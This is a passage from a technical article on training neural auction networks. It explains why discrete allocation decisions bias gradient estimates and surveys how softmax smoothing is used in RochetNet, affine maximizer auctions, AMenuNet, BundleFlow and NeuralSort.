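# Training neural auction networks through discrete allocation decisions: smooth approximations, straight-through gradients and their errors

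## Why an auction's allocation decision gives no usable gradient

Neural auction design uses machine learning to find the rules of an auction. The designer has several items to sell and usually wants to earn as much as possible from them. To do this, the designer writes the rules as a function with adjustable parameters, runs it on simulated bidders, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises revenue. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of derivatives of revenue with respect to each parameter. But an auction has to decide who gets each item, and this decision changes in jumps. As a parameter changes, an item stays with one bidder over a range of values and then passes abruptly to another bidder or back to the seller. The derivative on either side of the jump does not reflect the jump, even though it may greatly affect revenue.

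### Auctions as a learning problem

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, work with a standard model of n bidders and m items. Bidder i has a valuation function vᵢ, which gives the worth to that bidder of every set of items. In the simplest case, additive valuations, a set is worth the sum of its items. The auctioneer knows the probability distribution of the valuations but not the valuations themselves, and has to rely on bids, which are reports that need not be honest. An allocation rule g maps the bids b to who receives which items, and a payment rule t maps them to what each bidder owes. A bidder's utility is the value of what they receive less what they pay:

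uᵢ = vᵢ(gᵢ(b)) − tᵢ(b)

Revenue is the sum of the payments. An auction is truthful, or DSIC (dominant-strategy incentive compatible), if no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others bid. It satisfies individual rationality if a truthful bidder is never worse off than if they hadn't taken part. Truthfulness simplifies learning because the designer can compute revenue by applying the rules to true valuations, without working out how bidders would shade their bids.

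Where the rules do not guarantee truthfulness, designers measure the shortfall by regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay fixed. Averaged over valuations, it is

regretᵢ = E[ max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ],

where v′ᵢ is the misreport and v₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's valuations. The learning problem is then to maximize expected revenue subject to zero regret, with averages over sampled valuations in place of the expectations. Finding the best misreport is itself a hard search, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that a weak search makes regret look smaller than it is.

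Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item in 1981. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, a second-price auction earns 1/3 on average. Adding a minimum price of 1/2 raises this to 5/12, and *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Roughgarden, 2016) shows that no truthful auction does better. For two items and two such bidders, the optimal auction was still unknown in March 2025, according to the survey *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues).

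That gap is why researchers compute auctions instead of deriving them. In the early 2000s Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm wrote the design problem as a linear program, but such programs become hard to solve as auctions grow. Dütting and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve one for two bidders, three items and five possible values per item. Other researchers used learning theory to bound how many sampled valuations a designer needs. Dütting and colleagues used deep learning and named the research programme differentiable economics. According to the survey, the designer models the auction rules as a flexible neural network, builds as many of the constraints as possible into its architecture, and adds a penalty to the training loss for violations of the rest.

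One training step takes a batch of valuation profiles, often tens of thousands, computes the revenue on each, differentiates each revenue with respect to the parameters, and averages the derivatives. The designer wants the derivative of the average revenue, which in most of machine learning equals this average of the derivatives. The two differ for the exact rule, which is the allocation rule the seller runs at sale, with a true maximum and discrete choices.

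### Menus and affine maximizers

Much of the research on this problem uses auctions that pick the best-scoring entry from a list. For a single buyer the list is a menu. Option j gives the buyer each item with the probabilities in the vector αⱼ and costs −βⱼ, so βⱼ is the price with its sign reversed. The score of an option is its value less its price, and a null option (nothing, for nothing) is always available. The buyer's utility is therefore

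u(v) = max{ α₁·v + β₁, …, α_J·v + β_J, 0 }.

The auction chooses the option j* with the highest score and charges the buyer the value of that option minus the buyer's utility, αⱼ*·v − u(v) = −βⱼ*. The auction is truthful because the bid determines which option the buyer gets but does not change the options or their prices, and an honest bid gets the buyer the best option.

For one additive buyer and two items, with each value uniform on [0,1], the optimal menu offers either item for 2/3 or both for (4 − √2)/3, about 0.862. Manelli and Vincent found this menu analytically in 2006. A buyer with values 0.7 and 0.3 takes both items, because the buyer's surplus, value minus price, is 0.138 for the pair and 0.033 for the first item alone. RochetNet, Dütting and colleagues' single-buyer network, learns menus of this kind.

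With several bidders the usual counterpart is the affine maximizer auction (AMA). As Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, define it, an AMA has a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder and a boost λₖ for each candidate allocation aₖ. It picks the allocation with the highest weighted welfare plus boost:

k* = argmax over k of [ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(aₖ) + λₖ ]

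Bidder i then pays for the loss that their presence causes to the others, boosts included:

tᵢ = (1/wᵢ) · { max over k of [ Σ_{ℓ≠i} wℓvℓ(aₖ) + λₖ ] − [ Σ_{ℓ≠i} wℓvℓ(aₖ*) + λₖ* ] }

Bidder i's value minus the payment equals, up to the factor 1/wᵢ, the weighted and boosted welfare of the chosen allocation minus a term that i's bid cannot affect. The AMA is truthful because an honest bid makes it maximize that welfare. It is individually rational because adding a bidder with non-negative values never lowers the maximum. With one bidder and a weight of one, the AMA reduces to a menu, and the boosts take the place of the βⱼ.

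AMAs do not include every truthful auction. Roberts proved in 1979 that they would if bidders could have any value, positive or negative, for every outcome, including what their rivals receive. Ordinary auctions restrict those values, so a designer who searches only among AMAs may miss the optimum. The list of possible allocations can also be very long. *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of ways to divide m whole items among n bidders and the seller as (n+1)^m, which is more than 60 million for five bidders and ten items.

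### One buyer and a posted price

The smallest nontrivial menu has one item and one option besides the null, so the bidder either buys the item at price p or leaves it. Roughgarden points out that with one item and one bidder, the truthful auctions are exactly these posted prices and randomizations over them.

Let the buyer's value v be uniform on [0,1]. On one sampled buyer the revenue is

R(p; v) = p if v ≥ p, and 0 otherwise.

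A sale at price p happens with probability 1 − p, so expected revenue is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2.

A training program would differentiate revenue with respect to the price p one sample at a time. If v is above p, the sale goes through and revenue equals p, so the derivative is 1. If v is below p, revenue stays at 0 under any small change in price, so the derivative is 0. The average of these derivatives over buyers is the probability of a sale, 1 − p, but the derivative of expected revenue, p(1 − p), is 1 − 2p.

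| Price | Expected revenue | Average of per-sample derivatives | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The per-sample derivatives omit the term −p, which comes from buyers whose values are just above the price. Raising the price by a small amount δ brings in about δ(1 − p) more from the buyers who still buy. But the fraction δ of buyers with values between p and p + δ stop buying, and the seller loses the full payment p from each of them, or about δp in total. Both the gain and the loss are proportional to δ to first order, but the per-sample derivatives include only the gain. The loss gives the boundary term, the part of the revenue gradient that comes from valuations at which the allocation decision switches. For a general distribution with density f, this term equals −p·f(p).

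Gradient ascent without this term drives the seller's revenue towards zero. The average 1 − p is positive at every price below 1, so the price always rises. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at the best price, 1/2, ten steps raise the price to about 0.83 and lower expected revenue to 0.14. After fifty steps the price is above 0.997 and almost nobody buys. The procedure is maximizing p − p²/2, which has derivative 1 − p and is largest at p = 1, instead of expected revenue. A larger batch does not help, because the error is a bias, an average deviation from the true gradient, and averaging over more buyers only estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

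The same failure occurs when the learner is a bidder instead of the auction. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023) train bidders in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, the derivative of a bidder's utility with respect to the bid is −1 after a win and 0 after a loss. This gradient can only push the bid down, and in earlier experiments that used it, bids quickly fell to zero. Against a rival whose bid is uniform on [0,1], a bidder with value v who bids b has expected utility (v − b)b, so the true derivative is v − 2b and the best bid is v/2. The average of the per-sample derivatives is −b, which omits the term v − b, the profit from the extra auctions that a slightly higher bid would win.

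The posted price is a simplified example, but its revenue formula also appears in real auctions. *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* (Feng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2020) studies the minimum prices that publishers set when they sell advertising space. It splits revenue at a minimum price r into the excess of bids over r and a term r·Pr[v ≥ r], which is exactly posted-price revenue. Roughgarden recounts a 2008 field experiment in which Yahoo raised revenue by several percent by moving its minimum prices for search advertising halfway from a uniform 10 cents to the theoretical optimum for each keyword.

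### When averaging and differentiating do not commute

Leibniz's integral rule normally justifies swapping the derivative and the expectation. The version that Kohring and colleagues use requires the function and its derivative to be integrable over the random samples. It also requires the function to be absolutely continuous in the parameter for almost every sample, which rules out jumps. Posted-price revenue meets the integrability conditions but not the continuity condition, because the revenue from each buyer rises with the price up to the buyer's value v and then drops to zero.

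One point of discontinuity per buyer can make the average gradient wrong, even though the function is differentiable everywhere else. Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, found that Geng and colleagues overlooked this in a 2025 paper that trains a neural network to solve optimization problems with yes-or-no variables. They smoothed one step function in their loss but left another in place as a multiplier, arguing that differentiability almost everywhere was enough. Sornwanee's counterexample is nearly the same as the posted price with the inequality reversed: a function equal to x when a uniform random number falls below x, and 0 otherwise. Its derivative averages x, but the derivative of its expected value is 2x. Here the boundary term has the same sign as the rest, so the faulty gradient is too small but still points the right way. In the posted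 price the signs are opposite and the boundary term is larger above 1/2, so the faulty gradient points the wrong way there.

Such errors can go unnoticed for a while. In Sornwanee's one-variable example, the faulty gradient leads to the correct answer, while properly minimizing the stated loss can favour a solution that breaks the constraint more than half the time. That may explain why Geng and colleagues' method performed well despite its flawed theorem. But the example is little reason to rely on the faulty gradient, because Sornwanee also shows that with two or more variables, the averaged derivatives need not be the gradient of any function.

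Optimisation with a faulty gradient can also converge to the wrong point. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives an example where the objective is the smooth penalty −θ²/2 plus a step that adds 1 when s + θ ≥ 0, averaged over a standard normal s. Averaging the derivative over s gives −θ, which is zero at θ = 0. The true gradient also includes the normal density at θ, so it is about 0.4 at θ = 0, and the maximum is near θ = 0.37.

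For some models, the boundary term can be added back. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) expresses the term as an integral over the surface on which the model switches, and gives an unbiased estimate of it when the surface is simple enough, such as a flat plane. The surfaces in an AMA with additive bidders are also flat, because each consists of valuations at which two allocations have equal scores, and the scores are linear in the valuations. But there may be millions of allocations to compare, and the designer would need the density of valuations along every surface where the winning allocation changes. Samples do not supply this density directly, because under a continuous distribution the chance that a sampled profile lies exactly on a boundary is zero.

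Some earlier work on AMAs omitted the boundary term. According to Duan and colleagues, previous gradient methods for the subclass of AMAs they study held the winning allocations fixed while differentiating. *Optimizing Affine Maximizer Auctions via Linear Programming* (2020) improves the parameters step by step with a linear program, assuming that a small change leaves the outcome unchanged for most valuation profiles. This assumption is reasonable, and it holds in the posted-price example. A price change of δ alters the outcome for only a fraction δ of buyers there, but those buyers make up the boundary term.

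### The maximum and the maximizer

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, describe this difficulty beyond prices, for any problem that picks the best of finitely many options with scores linear in the parameters. The highest score is a continuous function of the parameters, and almost everywhere its gradient is the winning option. But the identity of the winner, the argmax, is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist where the winner changes.

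Ordinary gradient training doesn't work here because revenue depends on which allocation wins as well as on the highest scores. Duan and colleagues show this by rearranging the AMA payment formula so that total revenue is the bidders' value for the winning allocation plus a remainder built entirely from maxima. The remainder is continuous in the weights and boosts and has a usable gradient. But the value of the winning allocation changes only when a different allocation wins, so its derivative is 0 wherever it exists.

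For the posted price the split reads

R(p; v) = v·[v ≥ p] − max(v − p, 0),

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. This is the value that the sale creates, less the share of it that the buyer keeps. The buyer's share averages (1 − p)²/2, and the derivative of its negative is 1 − p, the same number as the naive gradient. The value created averages (1 − p²)/2, with derivative −p, which is the boundary term. Naive training thus raises the price to squeeze the buyer's share and takes no account of the value that disappears when a sale falls through.

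Researchers have worked around the missing gradient in four ways. Some smooth the decision during training with a differentiable surrogate, such as the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and gives the highest score the most weight. They then use the exact rule at sale. Others let the network allocate fractions of items and sell them as lotteries, in which each fraction is a bidder's probability of receiving the item, as Dütting and colleagues' multi-bidder network RegretNet does. A third group uses the exact choice to compute revenue but substitutes the derivative of a smooth function when computing the gradient, which is called the straight-through estimator. A fourth group, including Duan and colleagues, keeps the exact rule and estimates the gradient from the outcomes at randomly perturbed parameters.

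## Softmax in training, the exact maximum at sale

Most researchers who learn menus or affine maximizer auctions (AMAs) smooth the allocation decision during training and use the exact rule at sale. They do this because bidders then never face the smooth rule, which only has to help training find good parameters. The learned mechanism is still a menu or an AMA, with the usual guarantees.

### The posted price under a softmax

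A softmax with sharpness κ turns scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities:

softmaxₖ = exp(κsₖ) / Σⱼ exp(κsⱼ)

The posted price has two scores, v − p for buying and 0 for leaving, so during training the buyer "buys" with probability

σ = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(v − p))).

A buyer whose value equals the price buys half the time. A buyer with a value 0.1 above the price buys with probability 0.73 if κ is 10, and almost surely if κ is 100. Smoothed revenue from this buyer is pσ, and its derivative with respect to the price is

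σ − κpσ(1 − σ).

The first part is a soft version of the naive derivative, close to 1 for buyers whose values are well above the price and close to 0 for those whose values are well below it. The second part, which the naive derivative lacks, is negative and largest in magnitude for buyers near the price, whom a small increase would drive away. Averaged over buyers, it approaches the boundary term, −p, as κ grows. At a price of 0.8, the naive gradient was +0.2 and the true one −0.6. The softmax with κ = 10 gives −0.49, which at least has the correct sign.

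For values uniform on [0,1] the average smoothed revenue has a closed form:

(p/κ)·[ln(1 + exp(κ(1 − p))) − ln(1 + exp(−κp))]

A designer who maximizes this expression and then posts the resulting price to real buyers gets the following.

| κ | Best price under the softmax | Smoothed revenue at that price | Revenue at sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.829 | 0.292 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
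| 10 | 0.503 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The trained price is too high because a softmax with a low κ counts sales to buyers who would refuse that price. With κ = 2 and a price of 0.83, the smoothed model has a buyer with value 0.5 buying about a third of the time and paying the full price. At a price of 1/2, these false sales cancel the sales that the softmax leaves out among buyers with values above the price, so smoothed revenue is 1/4 for every κ. The distortion reduces the seller's revenue by under 3 percent at κ = 4 and is negligible at κ = 10.

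Uniform values make the softmax look somewhat better than it is. With them, the error in the best price shrinks exponentially with κ, but with a density that slopes at the price, it would shrink only in proportion to 1/κ². The designer can still choose κ = 1,000, but 99 percent of the boundary term then comes from buyers whose values are within 0.005 of the price, or about one buyer in a hundred. In a batch of 32,768, only about 330 buyers then carry nearly all of the signal, which helps explain why the batches in this field are so large.

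### A single item and several bidders

Myerson's theorem gives the form of the best single-item auction. It converts each bidder's value into a virtual value,

ψᵢ(vᵢ) = vᵢ − (1 − Fᵢ(vᵢ)) / fᵢ(vᵢ),

where Fᵢ(vᵢ) is the probability that bidder i's value is below vᵢ and fᵢ is the density. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it isn't negative. For a value uniform on [0,1] the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is zero at v = 1/2, the best posted price. If a distribution's virtual values sometimes fall as values rise, the designer first has to flatten the offending stretch, which economists call ironing.

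Dütting and colleagues built a network, MyersonNet, that learns these conversions from sampled valuations. Each bidder has a function made of 50 straight lines in five groups of ten. At a given bid, the function takes the highest value in each group, then the lowest of those five values. All the slopes are positive, so the function always rises, and the same parameters give its inverse. The network feeds the converted bids to a second-price auction with a minimum price of zero. The winner's price on the converted scale is the runner-up's converted bid or zero, whichever is higher, and the winner's inverse function turns that price back into money. Any set of strictly increasing functions gives a truthful auction, so training can adjust the lines freely.

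During training, a softmax allocates the item. Its inputs are the converted bids and a fixed zero for a dummy bidder, whose share is the probability that the seller keeps the item. The price rule stays the same because a maximum is already continuous.

Suppose two bidders have values 0.65 and 0.60, both drawn from the uniform distribution, and the network has learned the right conversion. The converted bids are 0.3 and 0.2, and the exact rule sells to the first bidder for 0.60. With κ = 10, the softmax gives the first bidder 71 percent of the item, the second 26 percent and the dummy 4 percent. Multiplying each real bidder's share by the price that bidder would pay on winning (0.60 for the first, 0.65 for the second) gives a smoothed revenue of 0.592. The second bidder's price is above that bidder's value, which would be unacceptable in a real sale but does no harm in a training step. With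 κ = 1,000, which Dütting and colleagues used, the second bidder's share is around e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the smoothed revenue matches the exact rule's 0.60.

MyersonNet was trained on 1,000 valuation profiles and tested on another 1,000, in four settings where the optimum is known. The learned auctions earned 99.4 to 100 percent of the optimal revenue, compared with 87 to 94 percent for a second-price auction without a minimum price. The weakest result came from a distribution that needs ironing, where the optimal conversion has a flat stretch. MyersonNet can only represent strictly increasing functions, so the softmax may not be the cause. With only 1,000 test profiles, part of these small gaps may also be sampling noise.

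*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) makes the same switch from softmax to maximum, also for a single item. Its network takes all the bids as input and outputs one number per bidder, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares of the item. Training maximizes the sum of each bidder's share times a "marginal profit", which replaces the virtual value when bidders' values are correlated. The training loss does not include payments. At sale, the bidder with the highest output wins the item.

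### RochetNet's menus

No formula like Myerson's is known for selling several items, even to one buyer. But Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that a one-buyer auction is truthful exactly when the buyer's utility, as a function of the item values, is convex, never falls as a value rises, and never rises faster than the value itself. The slope of the utility with respect to an item's value is then the probability that the buyer receives that item.

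A maximum of linear functions with slopes between 0 and 1 has all of these properties whatever its parameters are, and with enough linear functions it can approximate any utility that has them. RochetNet is such a maximum, which is the same thing as the menu of options introduced earlier. With pⱼ = −βⱼ for the price of option j, exact revenue is the price of the option with the highest score. Dütting and colleagues train on a softmax-weighted price instead:

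E[ Σⱼ pⱼ · softmaxⱼ(κ(α₁·v − p₁), …, κ(α_J·v − p_J)) ]

The training loss is the negative of this. The smoothed posted price above is the case of one real option and the null option.

Under the optimal menu, the exact rule sells the pair for 0.862 to the buyer with values 0.7 and 0.3, but the pair's score is only about 0.1 higher than that of the first item alone. With κ = 10, the softmax puts only 62 percent of the weight on the pair, and the smoothed payment is 0.68. With κ = 1,000, the weight on the other options is again too small to matter. In general, this weight shrinks exponentially with κ times the gap between the best and second-best scores, as a lemma in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) confirms.

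In the standard set-up, RochetNet has 1,000 options and κ = 1,000. The slopes start at random values between 0 and 1, and all prices start at zero. Each of the 20,000 training steps draws 32,768 fresh valuations, for a total of about 655 million simulated buyers. After each step, the program clips the slopes to between 0 and 1. Training takes about ten minutes.

Two benchmarks with two items have known optima. In the first, the buyer is additive with both values uniform on [0,1], as in the example above. The optimum earns 0.550, and so does RochetNet. In the second, the buyer wants at most one item and both values are uniform on [2,3]. Gregory Pavlov proved that the optimal menu offers either item for about 2.282 and a coin toss between them for about 2.115. That menu earns 2.137, and RochetNet earns 2.136. The second benchmark is the harder test because the network had to learn a lottery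 as well as prices.

For one additive buyer and up to six items with uniform values, Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Elias Koutsoupias proved that a particular family of bundle prices is optimal, and they conjectured the same for any number of items. Dütting and colleagues compared RochetNet with these prices for two to ten items, using about a billion test valuations for each number of items. The learned menu's revenue was always within 0.003 percent of the revenue from these prices. With ten items, the menu earned 3.477722, compared with 3.477781 for the bundle prices. The researchers made training easier for this experiment by using 10,000 options, forcing the menu to treat the items alike, and finishing with 20 small steps on batches of a billion valuations.

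RochetNet also found a previously unknown optimum. Dütting and colleagues trained it on a buyer whose values for two items are correlated, drawn uniformly from a triangle whose width depends on a parameter c. For c up to 1, the learned menu offered the two items only as a bundle. For larger c, it added a cheaper option that gives the buyer the second item for certain and the first with probability 1/c. The researchers guessed exact formulas from the learned menus, then proved them optimal with an argument that doesn't depend on the softmax. This is perhaps the best evidence for training on a softmax, because the resulting menus were accurate enough to suggest the exact solution.

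### Several bidders: lottery AMAs and AMenuNet

An AMA takes a maximum once to pick the allocation and again in each bidder's payment. During training, Curry and colleagues replace the winning allocation with a softmax-weighted average of the candidate allocations, and each highest score with an average score under the same kind of weights. Only the first replacement is needed to recover the boundary term, because a plain maximum already has a usable gradient. The second replacement slightly underestimates the highest score. At test time they use the exact AMA.

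Their other change is to learn the candidate allocations. Earlier AMAs listed every way to hand out whole items. A lottery AMA starts with 2,048 or 4,096 random allocations, each giving every bidder some probability of receiving each item. Training adjusts these probabilities together with the boosts. A separate softmax for each item, again with a dummy bidder, keeps the real bidders' probabilities from adding up to more than one. Training runs for 9,000 steps with 32,768 fresh valuation profiles per step and κ = 100.

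For two additive bidders and two items with uniform values, the best lottery AMA found by the smooth method earned 0.868. Selling the items separately with Myerson's auction earns 0.833, and selling them as one bundle earns 0.839. The best AMA from an earlier grid search earned 0.862, and a restricted type of AMA whose parameters Pingzhong Tang and Sandholm optimized directly earned 0.871. The smooth method therefore came close to the best known AMAs but didn't quite match them. Although it could use lotteries, it ended up allocating only whole items.

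On a distribution built to reward lotteries, with two bidders and four items, eight training runs of the lottery AMA earned 1.87 to 2.16. Eight runs restricted to whole items earned 0.63 to 1.46. The worst run with lotteries beat the best run without them, so lotteries clearly help. But the whole-item runs varied widely even though they differed only in their random starting parameters, so some of the gap probably comes from training that got stuck.

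The method had more trouble with larger auctions. With three bidders and ten items, its revenue was 5.345, just above the 5.31 from separate Myerson auctions. With five bidders and ten items, Curry and colleagues could not beat separate auctions in several attempts.

Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*, kept the softmax but trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to compute the allocations, weights and boosts instead of adjusting them directly. Their network, AMenuNet, takes descriptions of the bidders and items as input, which can be public features or just identity numbers. The bids are not an input, so the network's output is an ordinary AMA. The menu has at most 1,024 allocations, although three bidders and ten items allow more than a million ways to assign whole items. Duan and colleagues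 set κ to 500 and train for up to 8,000 iterations.

| Setting, values uniform on [0,1] | Separate Myerson auctions | Lottery AMA | AMenuNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.076 | 2.235 | 2.277 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.314 | 5.345 | 5.590 |
| 5 bidders, 5 items | 3.357 | 2.853 | 3.392 |

With three bidders and ten items, AMenuNet earned more than RegretNet's 5.541, although RegretNet is only approximately truthful, which can raise its revenue. A later network of RegretNet's type, also only approximately truthful, reached 5.919. AMenuNet's revenue fell to 5.026, below that of separate auctions, when a plain fully connected network replaced its transformer. Both versions used the same softmax, so the choice of network affected revenue more here than any plausible smoothing error would.

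All three methods have been tested on a problem with a single additive buyer and two items, one with values uniform on [4,7] and the other on [4,16]. The optimal revenue is 9.781, and RochetNet earned 9.779. In Duan and colleagues' tests, AMenuNet earned 9.622 and the lottery AMA earned 9.314, almost 5 percent below the optimum. For a single buyer, all three methods learn the same kind of menu and train it through a softmax. They differ in κ, learning rate, menu size and number of steps, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences. But RochetNet's result shows that the softmax does not by itself cause a loss of several percent on this problem.

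### Menus of bundles

The methods so far assume that a set of items is worth the sum of its items' values, or that the bidder wants only one item. If items complement each other, a menu has to specify which bundles the buyer gets, and 50 items form about 10¹⁵ bundles. *BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) handles this case for a single buyer.

Each menu option is a lottery over a few bundles, eight by default, with a price. Gradient descent can't adjust discrete bundles directly, so Wang and colleagues represent each bundle by a starting point in a continuous space. A differential equation carries this point to a vector of zeros and ones, where a one means the item is in the bundle. They first train the equation so that starting points end up near valid bundles. Then they freeze it and learn each option's starting points, lottery probabilities and price. The loss in this second stage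 uses the same softmax-weighted price as RochetNet, computed over 5,000 options, or 20,000 for the largest auctions. At test time the buyer gets the single best option.

Wang and colleagues tested BundleFlow on valuations from CATS, a standard collection of simulated combinatorial auctions. With 50 to 150 items, it earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much revenue as the alternatives. In one setting with 50 items, it earned 555, compared with 400 for the best menu with fixed bundles and 288 for a version of RochetNet adapted to bundles. With only ten items, where a menu of 5,000 can list every bundle, simpler menus did slightly better.

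Most of the gain comes from the lotteries. When each option could contain only one bundle, revenue in another 50-item setting dropped from 604 to 279. The alternatives also trained their prices through a softmax, except one that searched a grid for a single price, so the comparison is mostly between kinds of menu. But the results do show that softmax training still works with thousands of options, each involving a differential equation. Nobody has computed the optimum for auctions of this size, so we don't know how far the results are from it.

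### Work from 2026

Designers still train this way. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends AMAs to bidders whose values are correlated. Suppose two bidders compete for one item and their values always add up to 1. A seller who sees the second bidder's value knows the first bidder's and could charge exactly that, so the first bidder's price should fall as the second bidder's value rises. No AMA can do this, because a bidder's payment in an AMA never falls when a rival bids more.

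Sun and colleagues add a charge to each bidder's payment that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Bidders can't influence their own charge, so the auction stays truthful, but a charge set too high could leave a bidder worse off than not taking part. The training loss therefore penalizes this. Smoothing error is more of a concern here than in a plain AMA, because the charge has to stay just below the bidder's actual utility, which the softmax only estimates.

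Their solution is to train in two stages. They first train the AMA and the charges together through a softmax. They then freeze the AMA, compute winners, payments and utilities with the exact maximum, and adjust only the charges. The exact rule is as easy to train on in this second stage as the smooth one, because the parameters that control the allocation are fixed and no gradient has to pass through the allocation decision.

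With two bidders, two items and strongly correlated values, the new auction earned 0.853, compared with 0.748 for AMenuNet. In about 2 percent of the simulated profiles, some bidder still made a loss. When Sun and colleagues let those bidders withdraw without paying, revenue fell to 0.826. The advantage was much smaller with three bidders, ten items and weaker correlation, where the new auction earned 2.929 after withdrawals and AMenuNet earned 2.871.

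Two advertising papers use the softmax in a more routine way. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) trains a separate network for each bidder, which takes the other bidders' values as input and sets the prices on that bidder's menu. Training takes 10,000 steps, though in most cases the networks converge quickly and then keep oscillating. *DiffAuction* (2026), an auction for advertising in generated images, trains an AMA for 5,000 steps while gradually sharpening the softmax. At intervals it runs the exact rule on 16,384 validation profiles, and it keeps the version with the highest exact revenue. This check takes little computation and protects the designer if smoothed revenue keeps rising while exact revenue falls.

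### Temperature and its inverse

Reusing these settings requires checking what each paper means by "temperature". It usually means the number that scores are divided by, so a low temperature makes the softmax sharp and κ is 1 divided by the temperature. Some auction papers use it for the multiplier κ instead. Duan and colleagues set the "temperature" to 500 and note that the softmax approaches the exact choice as this number goes to infinity. Sun and colleagues, who build on AMenuNet, also give a temperature of 500, which is almost certainly a multiplier too.

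Curry and colleagues' 2022 preprint mixes the two senses of "temperature". It defines the temperature so that zero gives the exact maximum, but then reports a temperature of 100. The version published in 2023 corrects this by giving 100 as the inverse of the temperature. Anyone who used the preprint's number with its definition would set κ = 0.01, and the best posted price under smoothing would then be about 128, for an item worth at most 1.

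| Source | Setting as stated | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues | κ = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Curry and colleagues | inverse temperature 100 | 100 |
| Duan and colleagues | temperature 500 | 500 |
| Sun and colleagues | temperature 500 | 500 |
| Wang and colleagues | scaling factor rising from 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.001 to 0.2 |
| *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* | temperature 0.03 | 33 |
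| *DiffAuction* | temperature falling from 0.04 to 0.0005 | 25 to 2,000 |

Even after conversion, the numbers are comparable only if the buyers' values are on the same scale, because κ multiplies amounts of money. BundleFlow's final κ of 0.2 is less blunt than it looks next to RochetNet's 1,000, because BundleFlow's revenues are in the hundreds. For a buyer with values around 500, a κ of 0.2 is as sharp as a κ of 100 for values around 1.

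## Smooth versions of sorting and turn-taking

A menu or an AMA involves one choice from a list, but advertising auctions usually produce a ranking. The platform scores each ad and fills the slots on a page in order, starting with the highest-scoring ad. Some fair-division rules let people pick items in turn. Researchers smooth the sorting or turn-taking procedure itself because listing every ranking as a menu entry and applying the softmax from the previous section would be impractical. Ten ads alone can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways.

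### A softmax for each position

One way to write a ranking of n items is as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each item. A 1 in row i and column j means that item j comes i-th. Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, replace each row with a softmax. Their method, NeuralSort, needs a quantity for each position that is largest for the item that belongs there. For position i and item j with score sⱼ, it is

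(n + 1 − 2i)·sⱼ − Σₗ |sⱼ − sₗ|.

Replacing sⱼ with a variable x shows why this works. The first term has slope n + 1 − 2i. As x rises, it gets closer to the scores above it and further from those below, so the second term's slope is the number of scores above x minus the number below. Just below the i-th largest score, i scores lie above x and n − i below, so the total slope is 1. Just past that score, the total slope is −1. The total slope never increases as x rises, so the peak is at the i-th largest score.

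Row i of the relaxed table is then

softmax( ((n + 1 − 2i)s − A1) / τ ),

where s is the list of scores, A holds the absolute differences between them, and 1 is a column of ones, so A1 contains the row sums of A. The temperature τ is 1/κ.

For scores 3, 2 and 1, the row sums are 3, 2 and 3. The first row is a softmax of (6, 4, 2) − (3, 2, 3) = (3, 2, −1). With τ = 1 the whole table is:

| Position | Item with score 3 | Item with score 2 | Item with score 1 |
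|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Raising the middle score to 2.1 leaves the exact ranking unchanged but raises that item's share of first place from 0.265 to 0.286, a change that training can use. With only two scores, a buyer's value and a price, the row sums are equal and cancel, so the first row is the smoothed posted price again.

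Each row adds up to 1, but the columns need not. The middle item's column adds up to 1.11 and the other two to 0.95 each, so a smoothed auction can count an ad in more than one slot. At any temperature, the largest entries of the rows fall in different columns and give the true order, so the exact ranking is still easy to recover. Grover and colleagues note that a lower temperature makes the table more accurate but usually makes the gradient estimates noisier. *SoftSort* (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020) simplified the formula by making row i a softmax of how close each score is to the i-th largest, but its columns need not add up to 1 either.

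### Neural Auction

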